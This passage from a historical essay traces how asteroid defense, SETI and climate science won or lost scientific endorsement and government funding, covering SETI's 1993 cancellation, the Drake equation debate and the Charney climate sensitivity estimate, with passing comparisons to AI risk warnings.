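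On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded nearly 30 kilometers above Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the force of roughly 450,000 tons of TNT. The explosion injured about 1,600 people, and drivers recorded the fireball on dashboard cameras. The asteroid was far smaller than those NASA's search was designed to find, so even a completed survey would probably have missed it. Officials still took more interest in the threat, as they had after the comet, and a small research effort at Los Alamos on deflecting asteroids grew into a larger one with NASA. Visible events have repeatedly moved officials further than the evidence strictly warranted, and AI incidents could have the same effect.

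In 2016 NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office. Its first head was Lindley Johnson, a former Air Force officer who had helped write the 1990s study from which the office took its name. On Mellor's account, this military connection is significant. But the office is civilian, and its best-known project used no explosives. In September 2022 the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. Planners had expected the collision to shorten Dimorphos's orbit by about 10 minutes, but it shortened the orbit by about half an hour.

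DART was roughly the rehearsal Teller had asked for, without the bomb, and it revived the old worry. Before the collision, Open Forum's *Planet wars* asked whether the power to redirect asteroids would make war more likely. The spacecraft alone cost about $250 million, many times NASA's annual spending on finding asteroids in the early 2000s. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, was the next priority. Members of the Planetary Society wrote to their representatives about it from 2020 until Congress funded it in 2024, according to The Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact*.

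The warning system had its most serious test so far after astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. Early calculations gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The figure rose to about 3% in February 2025, and YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale. Further observations then showed that it would miss. Nobody had made a mistake, though to outsiders the episode looked like XF11 again. As astronomers collect observations, the region where an asteroid might pass shrinks. While the region still includes Earth, the planet takes up a growing share of it, so the calculated chance of impact rises. Usually the region then shrinks until it no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops to zero. Most correct warnings will follow this pattern, and the public will see many of them as telescopes improve.

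By 2026 NASA had an asteroid office, a working but unfinished search and one successful test of deflection. Governments had made less progress on how to act together. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) concludes from the YR4 episode that the world needs international agreements ready for use before the next threat. Morrison had described the difficulty two decades earlier. Deflecting an asteroid would mean moving its predicted point of impact across Earth's surface until the asteroid missed the planet, and that point would cross countries that had been in no danger. If the deflection failed partway, the asteroid would hit one of them.

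## Why SETI won scientific endorsement and lost its government funding

Astronomers who listen for signals from other civilizations won the backing of scientific bodies years before asteroid hunters did, but Congress still ended their program in 1993. They had published in leading journals, submitted to expert reviews, collected the signatures of Nobel laureates and agreed in advance how to handle a false alarm. The fullest account of how they lost their funding is in a NASA book, Vakoch (2014), *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*. It includes a chapter on the politics by the historian Stephen Garber and a memoir by John Billingham, the physician who ran the program from start to finish. Both accounts are sympathetic to SETI, and Garber relied mostly on people who had worked on it, so the opponents appear mainly through their speeches and press releases.

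### From two stars to a thousand telescopes

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that a civilization trying to attract attention would probably use microwaves. These radio waves travel at the speed of light, pass through cosmic dust and can cross great distances on fairly little power if sent in a narrow band of frequencies. Most natural sources spread their energy over a broad band, so a narrow signal would stand out. Cocconi and Morrison suggested listening near 1,420 megahertz, a frequency emitted by hydrogen, the most common element.

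Frank Drake, a young astronomer at Green Bank, West Virginia, had independently reached much the same idea. In April 1960 he pointed an 85-foot telescope at two nearby Sun-like stars and began Project Ozma, which lasted about two months. He picked up a patterned signal, but it came from a secret military radar. The next year the National Academy of Sciences sponsored a small meeting at Green Bank. Its participants concluded that the galaxy might contain fewer than a thousand civilizations able to communicate with us, or as many as a billion.

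NASA became involved through Billingham, who had designed the liquid-cooled undergarment for the Apollo spacesuits. In the summer of 1971, he and Bernard Oliver, the head of research at Hewlett-Packard, brought 20 professors to NASA's Ames Research Center in California to design a search system. Their plan, Project Cyclops, could grow to 1,000 antennas, each 100 meters across, at a cost of $6 billion to $10 billion. The team intended NASA to build the array in stages and search after each one, so a single dish costing a few million dollars might have been enough. But Billingham had asked for an artist's picture of the full array. He recalls that many people saw the picture and the price and concluded that detecting another civilization would cost billions. Garber thinks this impression left SETI without money for several years.

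### Proxmire attacks, and Sagan visits him

NASA began funding SETI studies in fiscal 1975, with $140,000. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, gave the program a Golden Fleece award, his way of mocking federal projects he thought wasteful. Billingham recalls that funding suffered as a result, but the dates do not fit this very well. The budget fell from $400,000 in fiscal 1977 to $130,000 in fiscal 1978, but fiscal 1978 had begun the previous October, and the budget rose to $300,000 the year after the award. Proxmire did more damage in 1981, when he sponsored an amendment that removed all of SETI's funding for the following year, and Billingham had to write a plan for closing the program.

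Hans Mark, who had supported SETI as director of Ames and was by then NASA's deputy administrator, called senior officials and leading scientists to a meeting in Washington, where they decided to put SETI back into the 1983 budget request. Carl Sagan then argued to Proxmire that a signal from another civilization would show that a society can survive its technological adolescence. This mattered to both men at a time when humanity's future looked uncertain. Proxmire dropped his opposition, and the program received $1.8 million for 1983.

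Scientists were publicly endorsing SETI at about the same time. In 1982 *Science* published a petition, organized by Sagan, that called for a coordinated worldwide search. Its 70 signers, seven of them Nobel laureates, included biologists such as Francis Crick, Stephen Jay Gould and Edward O. Wilson. That same year, the National Academy committee that sets priorities for American astronomy each decade listed SETI among seven moderate-sized new programs for the 1980s. These endorsements probably made it easier for NASA to keep asking for money, but Sagan won over the senator who had cut off the funding by talking with him.

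The field also acquired professional institutions. The International Astronomical Union, the worldwide society of astronomers, set up a commission on the search for life in 1984. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted rules for announcing a detection, under which a discoverer should share the data widely so other scientists can check it. SETI researchers had good reason to want such rules, because they had already seen false alarms from Drake's radar and from a 1965 Soviet report of a possible artificial signal, which American scientists traced to a quasar, a natural source. Asteroid astronomers adopted their public rating scale only after the XF11 scare.

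In 1991 the National Academy's next survey of astronomy recommended SETI again. These endorsements were less independent than they look. Drake played a major part in writing the first encouraging passage, in the Academy's survey for the 1970s. The SETI subcommittee for the 1982 survey consulted him, Oliver and other advocates at length, and Drake was also on the 1991 committee. Still, most members of these committees had no stake in SETI and could have objected. Garber found no major scientific organization that seriously disputed the search method, though scientists agreed much less about whether extraterrestrial intelligence existed.

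### A search that lasted a year

NASA's two centers for SETI had been quarreling about how to search since at least 1975, according to Reason's *NASA Flimflams Congress*. Ames wanted to listen to selected stars, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wanted to sweep the whole sky. Sweeping the telescope's beam covers every direction but makes the search about a thousand times less sensitive. NASA decided to do both, over ten years and for about $100 million. A prototype receiver had already picked up the 1-watt transmitter on the Pioneer 10 spacecraft from 4.5 billion miles away. The scientists were in a hurry because new communications satellites were filling the quiet part of the radio spectrum with noise.

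The appendix to Garber's chapter gives NASA's funding for the program in every fiscal year:

| Fiscal year | Thousands of dollars | Fiscal year | Thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 140 | 1985 | 1,505 |
| 1976 | 310 | 1986 | 1,574 |
| 1977 | 400 | 1987 | 2,175 |
| 1978 | 130 | 1988 | 2,403 |
| 1979 | 300 | 1989 | 2,260 |
| 1980 | 500 | 1990 | 4,233 |
| 1981 | 1,895 | 1991 | 11,500 |
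| 1982 | 0 | 1992 | 12,250 |
| 1983 | 1,800 | 1993 | 12,000 |
| 1984 | 1,500 | Total | 56,875 |

Billingham remembers larger sums, including $16.8 million for 1991 and a total of just under $78 million. By either count, the budget nearly tripled in 1991, when NASA was building the search equipment, and the increase drew attention in Congress. During the debate, Representative Silvio Conte of Massachusetts said he didn't want to spend millions looking for aliens when a tabloid full of them cost 75 cents. In April 1992 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee persuaded the House to strip the money from a bill setting out NASA's programs. He called the search "this ridiculous luxury", as Veggeberg reported in *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*. A Senate appropriations subcommittee saved the funding, partly thanks to Jake Garn of Utah, who had flown on the Space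 Shuttle and spoke about extraterrestrial life in terms of his religious faith.

That year the program also changed its name from the Microwave Observing Project to the High-Resolution Microwave Survey. NASA moved it from the life sciences division to the solar system exploration division and attached it to a program for finding planets around other stars. Garber presents the name change as NASA's response to political pressure, whereas Billingham writes that Congress ordered it.

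The search began on October 12, 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's arrival in the Americas, with speeches at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. The celebration may have drawn the attention of Senator Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat who already wanted to end SETI. At a hearing on the next budget, he told NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, that "something in your budget doesn't pass the smell test", according to KQED. Goldin, new to the job, knew little about the program and later said he wished someone had warned him.

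On September 22, 1993, Bryan offered a last-minute amendment to end the funding. Senators Barbara Mikulski, Phil Gramm and Jay Rockefeller spoke passionately against it, but the Senate passed it 77 to 23, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993). House and Senate negotiators accepted the cut and left $1 million to close the program. Bryan said he hoped this was the end of "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense".

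### Why Congress cancelled it

Garber blames the cancellation on the budget deficit and on the program's small size, weak allies, association with UFOs and lack of early results. Other votes from the same week, and earlier attempts to cut SETI's funding that failed, allow a rough test of each explanation.

Bryan gave the deficit as his reason for cutting SETI, and told the Senate that the money could build 150 houses in Nevada. The deficit explains why senators wanted to cut something, but hardly why they chose SETI. That same week they voted 59 to 40 to keep the space station, which was to receive $1.946 billion, about 158 times as much as SETI. They also voted to keep a new rocket motor for the Space Shuttle. Gramm, who defended SETI, had co-written the main deficit-reduction law of the 1980s. Perhaps senators who had just voted for the station saw cutting SETI as an easy way to look thrifty.

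SETI's small budget is a better explanation. The staff built much of their own equipment, so the program gave work to few contractors, and no large aerospace company lobbied for it. Contracts don't guarantee survival, though. Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics machine, at about the same time, even though the White House had requested $640 million for it in a single year. But the collider also suffered from mismanagement and disputes among physicists. Being small had not always hurt SETI, which received between $1.5 million and $2.4 million a year from 1983 to 1989 without a serious attack. By 1993 it had grown enough to attract notice, but it was still too small to have powerful defenders.

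SETI's allies had also become weaker. Garn had retired from the Senate in January 1993. Goldin and Wesley Huntress, the NASA official who had been unenthusiastic about the asteroid search, both supported SETI in public, but the agency had used much of its influence on the station. Biologists and astronomers each tended to treat SETI as the other field's responsibility. Some planetary scientists in its new division feared that its troubles would taint their own work. Jill Tarter, the project scientist, tried for over a year to arrange a meeting with Bryan, but when his office finally called, at the last minute, nobody from NASA was available. Linda Billings, then a contractor for the program, thought its managers had also done too little to cultivate friendly congressional staff. SETI had survived earlier attacks when Mark, Sagan or Garn intervened at the right moment, but nobody did so in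 1993. The margin of 54 votes suggests that one more ally would not have changed the result.

Opponents joked about SETI's connection with UFOs. Congressional staff told Veggeberg that members could easily get their names in print by linking SETI to little green men. But politicians had been making such jokes since at least 1990, and the program had kept its money through three budgets, so ridicule alone cannot explain why it lost its funding when it did. Ridicule probably does explain why Bryan picked SETI out of all the small items in an $87 billion bill.

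The lack of results seems to have mattered least. Bryan complained that NASA had "yet to bag a single little green fellow", but the search had run for only one year of a planned ten, and its targeted part had observed for only 200 hours. The space station had produced no results either. Still, SETI has unusual difficulty showing progress. Astronomers lower the estimated risk of an impact a little with each asteroid orbit they calculate, but they learn almost nothing about other stars from finding one silent. Tarter said the program had to ask Congress for more money on the strength of its previous "failures". In February 1994 President Clinton's science adviser, John Gibbons, remarked that if anything obvious were out there, we would probably have heard it by then.

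None of these objections was scientific, so the scientists' endorsements did little to protect the program. The endorsements had shown that SETI was real research, which helped with anyone willing to listen. Gary Coulter, the program's manager at NASA headquarters, said that every opponent he had known who heard the case became at least neutral. Bryan refused to hear it. He didn't need to refute the National Academy of Sciences, because few Nevada voters would punish him for ignoring it and any senator who defended SETI risked ridicule.

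### The Drake equation and a chance nobody can estimate

Bryan's complaint does touch on a question that divides scientists too, which is whether to pay for a search when nobody can say how likely it is to succeed. As an agenda for the 1961 meeting at Green Bank, Drake wrote down a formula for the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, N:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of planets suitable for life in each such system. Life arises on a fraction fl of the suitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction fi of those with life, and a fraction fc of those with intelligence produce a civilization that can communicate across space. L is the number of years such a civilization remains detectable. The first six factors multiply to give the number of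 new civilizations each year, and multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at any one time. In the same way, a town with 100 births a year and an average lifespan of 80 years has about 8,000 people.

Drake's estimate of N was about 10,000, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that ten stars form each year, half have planets, each of those stars has two planets suitable for life, and life arises on all of them. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets, one in ten intelligent species learns to communicate, and civilizations last 100,000 years, then N is 10,000. If intelligence instead evolves on one planet in a million, N falls to 0.1, and we are probably alone. Critics pointed out that scientists had hard data on just one of the seven factors. The equation helps identify which quantities are unknown, but it doesn't supply their values. Estimates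 of AI extinction risk have the same problem when they multiply several probabilities that nobody has measured.

Ernst Mayr, a Harvard zoologist and leading evolutionary biologist, thought SETI was too unlikely to succeed to justify a search. He argued this with Carl Sagan in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), which the Planetary Society printed in its magazine. Mayr listed eight conditions for SETI to succeed. He thought life could probably originate repeatedly and other habitable planets probably existed, but he rated the other six conditions improbable, and the evolution of high intelligence highly improbable. He wrote that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth and only one developed the intelligence to found a civilization, and that of at least 20 human civilizations, only one learned to send signals into space.

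Mayr also thought that civilizations are too short-lived to find each other. He imagined astronomers on another planet who send signals to Earth for a billion years without an answer. In 1800 they decide to try for one more century, and in 1900 they give up, concluding that Earth has no intelligent life.

Mayr multiplied six improbabilities and concluded that success was improbable to an astronomic degree. But that conclusion depends on how improbable each condition is, and he never gave numbers. If each has a one in ten chance, all six together have a one in a million chance. Sagan put the number of stars in the galaxy at 400 billion, so if each had one suitable planet, there would still be 400,000 successes. Mayr needed at least one factor to be far smaller, and his best candidate was the figure of one species in 50 billion.

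Sagan objected that Mayr was counting the wrong thing. SETI needs only one technological species per planet, and the one inhabited planet we know of produced one, with perhaps 5 billion years of evolution still to come. If we can extrapolate from Earth, technology looks common, and if we can't, Mayr's figure is worthless too. This is a good reply to Mayr, but it gives little reason for optimism, because only a planet that has produced intelligent beings has anyone on it to ask how common they are. Earth's history would therefore look the same to us whether intelligence was common or extremely rare.

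Sagan and Mayr also disagreed about whether evolution favors intelligence. Sagan and Drake had earlier assumed, in their Scientific American article *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, that intelligence and technology have "a high survival value". Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants do well without either. Sagan then argued that any civilization that lasts long enough must learn to track and deflect asteroids, so long-lived civilizations will have radio technology. Mayr called this totally unrealistic and asked how surviving an impact would select for skill in electronics.

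By the end Mayr had made clear that he thought intelligent life elsewhere was possible. He objected that the available equipment had virtually no chance of finding it, and that we would learn nothing from a negative result. Sagan quoted the 1982 petition, whose signers held that no argument made in advance should serve as "a substitute for an observational program". Cocconi and Morrison had argued similarly in 1959 that the probability of success is hard to estimate but is zero if we never search. That is true of any search, even for something that doesn't exist, so it can't show that SETI deserves money. Whoever sets a budget has to make some judgment before the search begins.

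The stronger argument for SETI was that it cost little and a discovery would be enormously important. Even some skeptics accepted this. The astronomer Robert Rood and the physicist James Trefil put the chance of other sentient life in the galaxy at 3%, yet Rood later joined the search. The biologist Zen Faulks thought the long odds should limit how much effort went into SETI, but that stopping altogether would be foolish. At its peak the program took about 0.1% of NASA's budget. Whether that was worth spending depends on the value of a discovery, which no equation can calculate.

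### Private money and a new word

After the vote, Oliver raised money from wealthy acquaintances in Silicon Valley. The donors included William Hewlett and David Packard, the founders of his old company, Gordon Moore of Intel, and Paul Allen of Microsoft. The SETI Institute, a nonprofit that had been a NASA contractor, collected $7.5 million, borrowed NASA's equipment and continued the targeted search. The search became Project Phoenix, named after the bird that rises from its ashes (Sankaran, 1994, *Private Money Keeps Hunt For E.T.'s Alive*). It observed about 800 stars between 1995 and 2004 and found nothing. JPL's survey of the whole sky ended for lack of money.

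Private donors kept SETI research going but did not give it stable funding. Allen gave $25 million in 2001 for an array of 350 dishes in California, and the institute raised about as much again, but the money paid for only 42 dishes. The array needed roughly $2.5 million a year for operations and research. In April 2011 the institute had to shut it down after the National Science Foundation and the state of California cut their support. It reopened that December with $200,000 from a public appeal and help from the Air Force, which was interested in using it to track objects in space. Yuri Milner, a technology billionaire, later pledged $100 million over ten years. Jason Wright, an astronomer who works on SETI, wrote in the Scientific American article *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* that actual spending was far below the pledge. He described a field with a handful of practitioners and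 almost no way to train more. This fits Frickel and Gross's theory, in which a movement's success depends on grants and jobs.

NASA meanwhile spent heavily on the search for simpler life. It founded an astrobiology institute in 1998, which grew to more than 700 researchers, yet in its 2015 strategy it stated that traditional SETI "is not part of astrobiology" and was well funded by private sources. According to Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Astrobiology* (2018), Tarter and several colleagues called the distinction arbitrary and wrote that life is a continuum "from microbes to mathematicians". Ridicule may not be the only reason for the difference, since microbes may live on moons that a spacecraft can reach, and astronomers can look for them without assuming that anyone is transmitting. But the exclusion was also political. Tarter told Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for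 Aliens* that Bryan had warned the administration not to bring SETI back, and SETI became "the four-letter S-word" at NASA headquarters.

Some government money did return. According to Centauri Dreams, a National Science Foundation ban on SETI funding ended in 2000, and SETI became eligible for NASA grants in 2001. In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter credits a later change to Alan Stern, who ran NASA's science programs until 2008. Near the end of his tenure, he reworded the agency's call for proposals to include "technosignatures", detectable signs of technology such as radio transmissions, city lights or industrial pollution. Tarter won a NASA grant to develop search technology, and a few other researchers may have received similar ones. In 2018 a House bill recommended that NASA spend $10 million a year for two years on technosignatures, the first such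 proposal in Congress in 25 years. SETI researchers credited it to Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who liked astronomy.

The word "technosignatures" did not stop the jokes. At a committee hearing on the bill, Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson complained that Republicans were taking money from climate research for "searching for space aliens". The name "High-Resolution Microwave Survey" had not protected the program in 1993 either, since everyone in the Senate knew what it was. A bland name can keep a program out of headlines, but it can't hide the program from a legislator who is looking for it. "Technosignatures" did improve on the earlier names by matching "biosignatures", the signs of simple life that NASA was already paying to find, so a reviewer could treat a SETI proposal as related to respectable work. Astronomers had also discovered thousands of planets around other stars since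 1993, which probably did more than any change of name to make the subject seem less silly.

In 2025 and 2026 SETI still seems to depend mainly on donors and occasional grants. The ten-year term of Milner's 2015 pledge has ended. NASA describes itself on its website as "still very much interested in astrobiology and technosignatures", but it runs no search program on the scale of the one Congress cancelled.

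## How climate science gained formal assessments and met organized opposition

Climate scientists gained something SETI researchers never had, a permanent panel in which nearly all the world's governments review the state of the science and agree on a summary of it. Their early history doesn't fit very well with the pattern of researchers being ridiculed for decades until events proved them right.

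### Were the first warnings laughed at?

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius spent up to a year calculating by hand how the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air affects the Earth's temperature. He made these first calculations to explain the ice ages, not to warn of future warming. He concluded that halving the CO2 would cool the planet by 5 to 6°C and that doubling it would warm the planet by about as much. At the rate people were then burning coal, he expected a doubling to take 3,000 years. According to *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, by Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, he told an audience in Stockholm that the warming would let their descendants live "under a warmer sky".

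In 1900 another Swede, Knut Ångström, published an apparent refutation. His assistant had passed infrared radiation, the invisible heat that warm objects give off, through a tube of CO2, then repeated the test with a third less gas. The gas absorbed almost as much as before. It therefore seemed to be saturated, meaning it already blocked all the radiation it could, so adding more would change nothing. Water vapor, which is far more plentiful, also appeared to block the same wavelengths.

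The assistant's measurement was slightly off, but Ångström's bigger mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube. Earth loses heat to space mainly from high, thin air, where there is little enough gas overhead for radiation to escape. Adding CO2 raises this level to colder air, which radiates less. The planet then loses less heat than it receives from the Sun, and it warms until the two balance again. This happens even if the air near the ground absorbs all the heat radiation that reaches it. Arrhenius replied that the important layers were the upper ones, which contained very little water vapor. According to Spencer Weart's history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (American Institute of Physics, 2026), other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood him. In 1951 a standard meteorology reference work still described the theory as abandoned.

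Guy Stewart Callendar's case comes closest to ridicule. He was a British steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, and in February 1938 he told the Royal Meteorological Society that the world was warming and that burning fuel was partly responsible. He had averaged records from 147 weather stations by hand, found a rise of about 0.06°C per decade, and calculated that CO2 accounted for about half of it. According to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist* (2024), Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the link "rather a coincidence" and implied that a non-expert could not understand the atmosphere well enough to make such a calculation. Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world* (2013) takes the discussion printed with Callendar's paper as a sign that the professors saw him as a naive amateur.

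Most of the printed discussion of Callendar's paper is about evidence, though some of it is condescending. J. H. Coste congratulated Callendar on his courage and perseverance, then asked whether CO2 was really increasing, since chemists' methods of measuring it had changed. David Brunt thought the recent warming was no more striking than changes in the late eighteenth century. C. E. P. Brooks agreed that the climate had warmed but thought shifting winds could explain it. Another participant asked for more about how carbon moves between air and sea, and Callendar answered that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as the paper (Archer and Pierrehumbert 2011, *The Sky is Rising!*).

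Some of these objections were good. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) found that Callendar's temperatures agree closely with modern reconstructions. But climate scientists now think that much of the warming he saw was natural, and Archer and Pierrehumbert write that the human influence did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. Callendar was right that CO2 was rising and that it warms the planet, but his temperature record probably did not yet show the effect. His critics were right to doubt the record, though they were wrong about the physics. In 1960 Callendar listed reasons why leading climate scientists had not taken to his theory, the last of which was that they had not thought of it themselves.

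Scientists mostly ignored the early greenhouse theory or disputed it on technical grounds. The giggle factor played little part, because nobody was predicting a disaster. Like Arrhenius, Callendar expected warming to do good, by extending farmland northward and delaying the return of the glaciers. Most scientists also believed that nature kept itself in balance and that people were too small a force to disturb it, which made the theory seem implausible but hardly laughable. The warning about human extinction from AI is more like the asteroid claim in this respect, because it predicts a disaster.

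### Measurements made for other reasons

In *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, Weart writes that scientists learned "almost nothing of value" about global warming for more than half a century after 1896. Progress resumed in the 1950s largely by accident, because the American military was paying for research on infrared radiation to help weapons engineers. The new measurements showed that the absorption bands of CO2 and water vapor, which had seemed solid, are clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the two gases' lines do not coincide. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass, who normally did calculations for weapons engineers, used a computer to follow the radiation through the atmosphere layer by layer. He found that doubling CO2 would warm the surface by 3 to 4°C. His calculation left out changes in clouds and was too crude to convince many people, but it refuted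 the saturation argument.

The other main objection was that the oceans, which hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, would absorb whatever people emitted. Seawater contains chemicals that resist changes in acidity, and Roger Revelle of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography worked out that the surface layer could therefore absorb only about a tenth as much extra CO2 as a simple calculation suggested. He gave the point little prominence in a 1957 paper that few readers understood. Two years later, the Swedish meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson explained it clearly and predicted that atmospheric CO2 would rise by about 25% by 2000.

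Nobody yet knew for certain whether carbon dioxide in the air was increasing. A Scandinavian network of 15 stations had found readings that differed by up to a factor of two, and a leading authority thought it almost hopeless to get reliable estimates this way. Charles David Keeling thought that better instruments and cleaner air would remove most of the noise. Revelle hired him, and in 1958 Keeling began measuring on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and in Antarctica. By 1960 he could report a rise at about the rate expected if the oceans were leaving most of the gas in the air. The Antarctic station soon closed for lack of money, but the Hawaiian measurements continued, and the concentration there rose from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 421 by 2024.

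Keeling's curve let a skeptical official see that carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere, which was the first step of the argument. It helped climate science partly as the catalog of orbits helped asteroid defense, but it could not show how much the planet would warm. Most scientists had little interest in that question through the 1960s. In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought that at worst the world might warm by 2°C over 400 years, which "can hardly be called cataclysmic".

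### From an appendix to a panel

The first formal assessment appeared in a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, which President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published in November 1965. Most of the report concerned familiar problems such as pesticides and sewage, but Revelle, Keeling and three colleagues wrote an appendix on CO2, which they called "the invisible pollutant". They thought the increase in CO2 might produce "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate" by 2000. As a possible remedy, they considered scattering reflective particles over the oceans, at about $500 million a year, but they did not propose burning less fuel. Little came of the appendix, even though it had the authority of the White House. An advisory report can give a claim some standing without making anyone responsible for acting on it.

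Fourteen years later, the White House again asked scientists about CO2. The JASON group, mostly physicists who advise the government on defense, had estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the world by 2.4°C, and President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, wanted to know whether specialists agreed. The National Academy of Sciences gathered nine scientists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days in July 1979. MIT meteorologist Jule Charney chaired the group, which included Bolin. Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, describes the result as the first comprehensive assessment of climate change due to CO2.

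According to the foreword to the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the academy's Climate Research Board, which oversaw the study, hoped to find "unbiased viewpoints" by going outside its own membership. The separation was incomplete, because Cecil Leith, one of the study group's nine members, also sat on the board. So did Joseph Smagorinsky, who directed the laboratory that had produced some of the main results under review. The board also included a retired Mobil Oil executive, so it was not simply a group of environmentalists.

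Charney's group limited its task to a question that physicists could answer without agreeing about energy policy. Its members said they were not competent to predict how much fuel society would burn, so they assumed that CO2 would double and estimated only how much the planet would then warm.

### How the Charney panel reached 1.5 to 4.5 degrees

The panel checked the computer models against a simple energy balance:

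warming = ΔQ ÷ λ

Here ΔQ is the extra heating from doubled CO2, about 4 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. The feedback parameter λ is how much more heat the planet sheds, in watts per square meter, for each degree it warms. If nothing changes except the temperature, λ is about 4 and the Earth warms by 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. That cuts λ to about 2 and raises the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice also expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. This lowers λ to roughly 1.7 and raises the warming to about 2.4°C.

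Nobody knew whether changes in clouds would add to the warming or reduce it. Allowing for this and other uncertainties, the panel put λ at 1.7 plus or minus 0.8, or between 0.9 and 2.5. Dividing 4 by each of these gives a range of about 1.6 to 4.4°C. Although the error in λ is symmetric, the range extends much further above 2.4°C than below it, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. For the same reason, later scientists found it easier to rule out very low warming than very high warming.

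The panel also had a few three-dimensional simulations from two groups, led by Syukuro Manabe in Princeton and James Hansen at NASA in New York. The more realistic simulations gave between 2 and 3.5°C. The panel judged that the most probable value was near 3°C, "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". Richard Kerr reported a less formal account from Manabe in *Science* in 2004. According to Manabe, he told the panel that his model warmed by 2°C, and Hansen said that his warmed by 4°C. Charney thought half a degree was a reasonable margin of error, so he subtracted it from the lower figure and added it to the higher one.

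Both accounts may be accurate, since the energy balance gives nearly the same range and would have made Charney's half-degrees look sensible. But the range was a judgment by nine people, who did not say how likely the true value was to lie outside it. Later panels kept the numbers but changed what they meant. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range had become an anchor, which scientists kept partly because changing it would have unsettled policymakers. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), written by a second academy panel, left the estimate essentially unchanged, and the IPCC still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013. In 2021, using evidence from past climates and observed warming as well as models, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Charney's group had been right about the middle of the range with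 very little data, probably because its members understood the physics well enough not to rely on the models alone.

### The same science and the opposite advice

Verner Suomi, the chairman of the Climate Research Board, wrote in his foreword that the oceans would slow the warming at first, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". In 1980 Congress ordered a fuller study of CO2, and William Nierenberg, the director of Scripps and a member of Suomi's board, became its chairman. His committee's report, *Changing Climate*, appeared in October 1983. It accepted the Charney range, but its synthesis advised "caution, not panic" and recommended research rather than any early limit on fossil fuels.

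The difference came mostly from the committee's economists, William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling, whose chapters stressed how little anyone knew about energy use a century ahead and how well people might adapt. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Drew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had used these chapters to play down the natural scientists' alarming findings. His defenders answer that the other members approved the synthesis and that waiting for better knowledge was a respectable view at the time.

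A few days before the academy's report appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published a more worrying study. President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, promptly used the academy's conclusions to dismiss the EPA study as alarmist. A formal assessment lends credibility to its authors' advice as well as to their scientific findings. Readers who want to know the state of the evidence have to separate the two, and officials have little reason to help them.

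### Why governments wanted a panel they could supervise

In October 1985, about 90 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach, Austria, at the invitation of two United Nations agencies and an international council of scientific unions. They had new calculations showing that methane and other gases would together add nearly as much warming as CO2, so the equivalent of doubled CO2 might arrive by the 2030s. In their statement, they said that the first half of the 21st century could bring a temperature rise greater than any in human history, and they urged governments to consider a treaty. The scientists attended as individuals, and governments neither controlled the statement nor had to accept it.

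Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, had just helped negotiate an agreement on the ozone layer. He hoped to repeat that success and pressed the United States to act. American agencies disagreed about how to respond, as Shardul Agrawala described in a 1998 article on the IPCC's origins. Officials at the EPA and some at the State Department wanted to move toward a treaty. The Department of Energy doubted the Villach findings and objected that government officials had not prepared them. The agencies compromised on a new assessment that governments would carry out themselves. Pearce and Mahony (2023) similarly write that competing American departments wanted government oversight of knowledge with such large consequences.

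The IPCC offered those who feared a treaty a delay and some influence over the scientists, and it offered those who wanted one findings that governments would struggle to disown later. A literature review by Allan says the panel was meant to "reassert governmental control" over the science. The book chapter *Origin and Design* notes that the panel's intergovernmental status gave policymakers a direct way to influence its work. The IPCC held its first meeting in Geneva in November 1988, with Bolin as chairman.

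That summer the United States had suffered a severe heat wave and drought, and on June 23 Hansen had told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the warming was real. The UN agencies had already agreed in 1987 to set up the IPCC, but the summer of 1988 gave the panel a much larger audience and made officials more willing to act on what it found.

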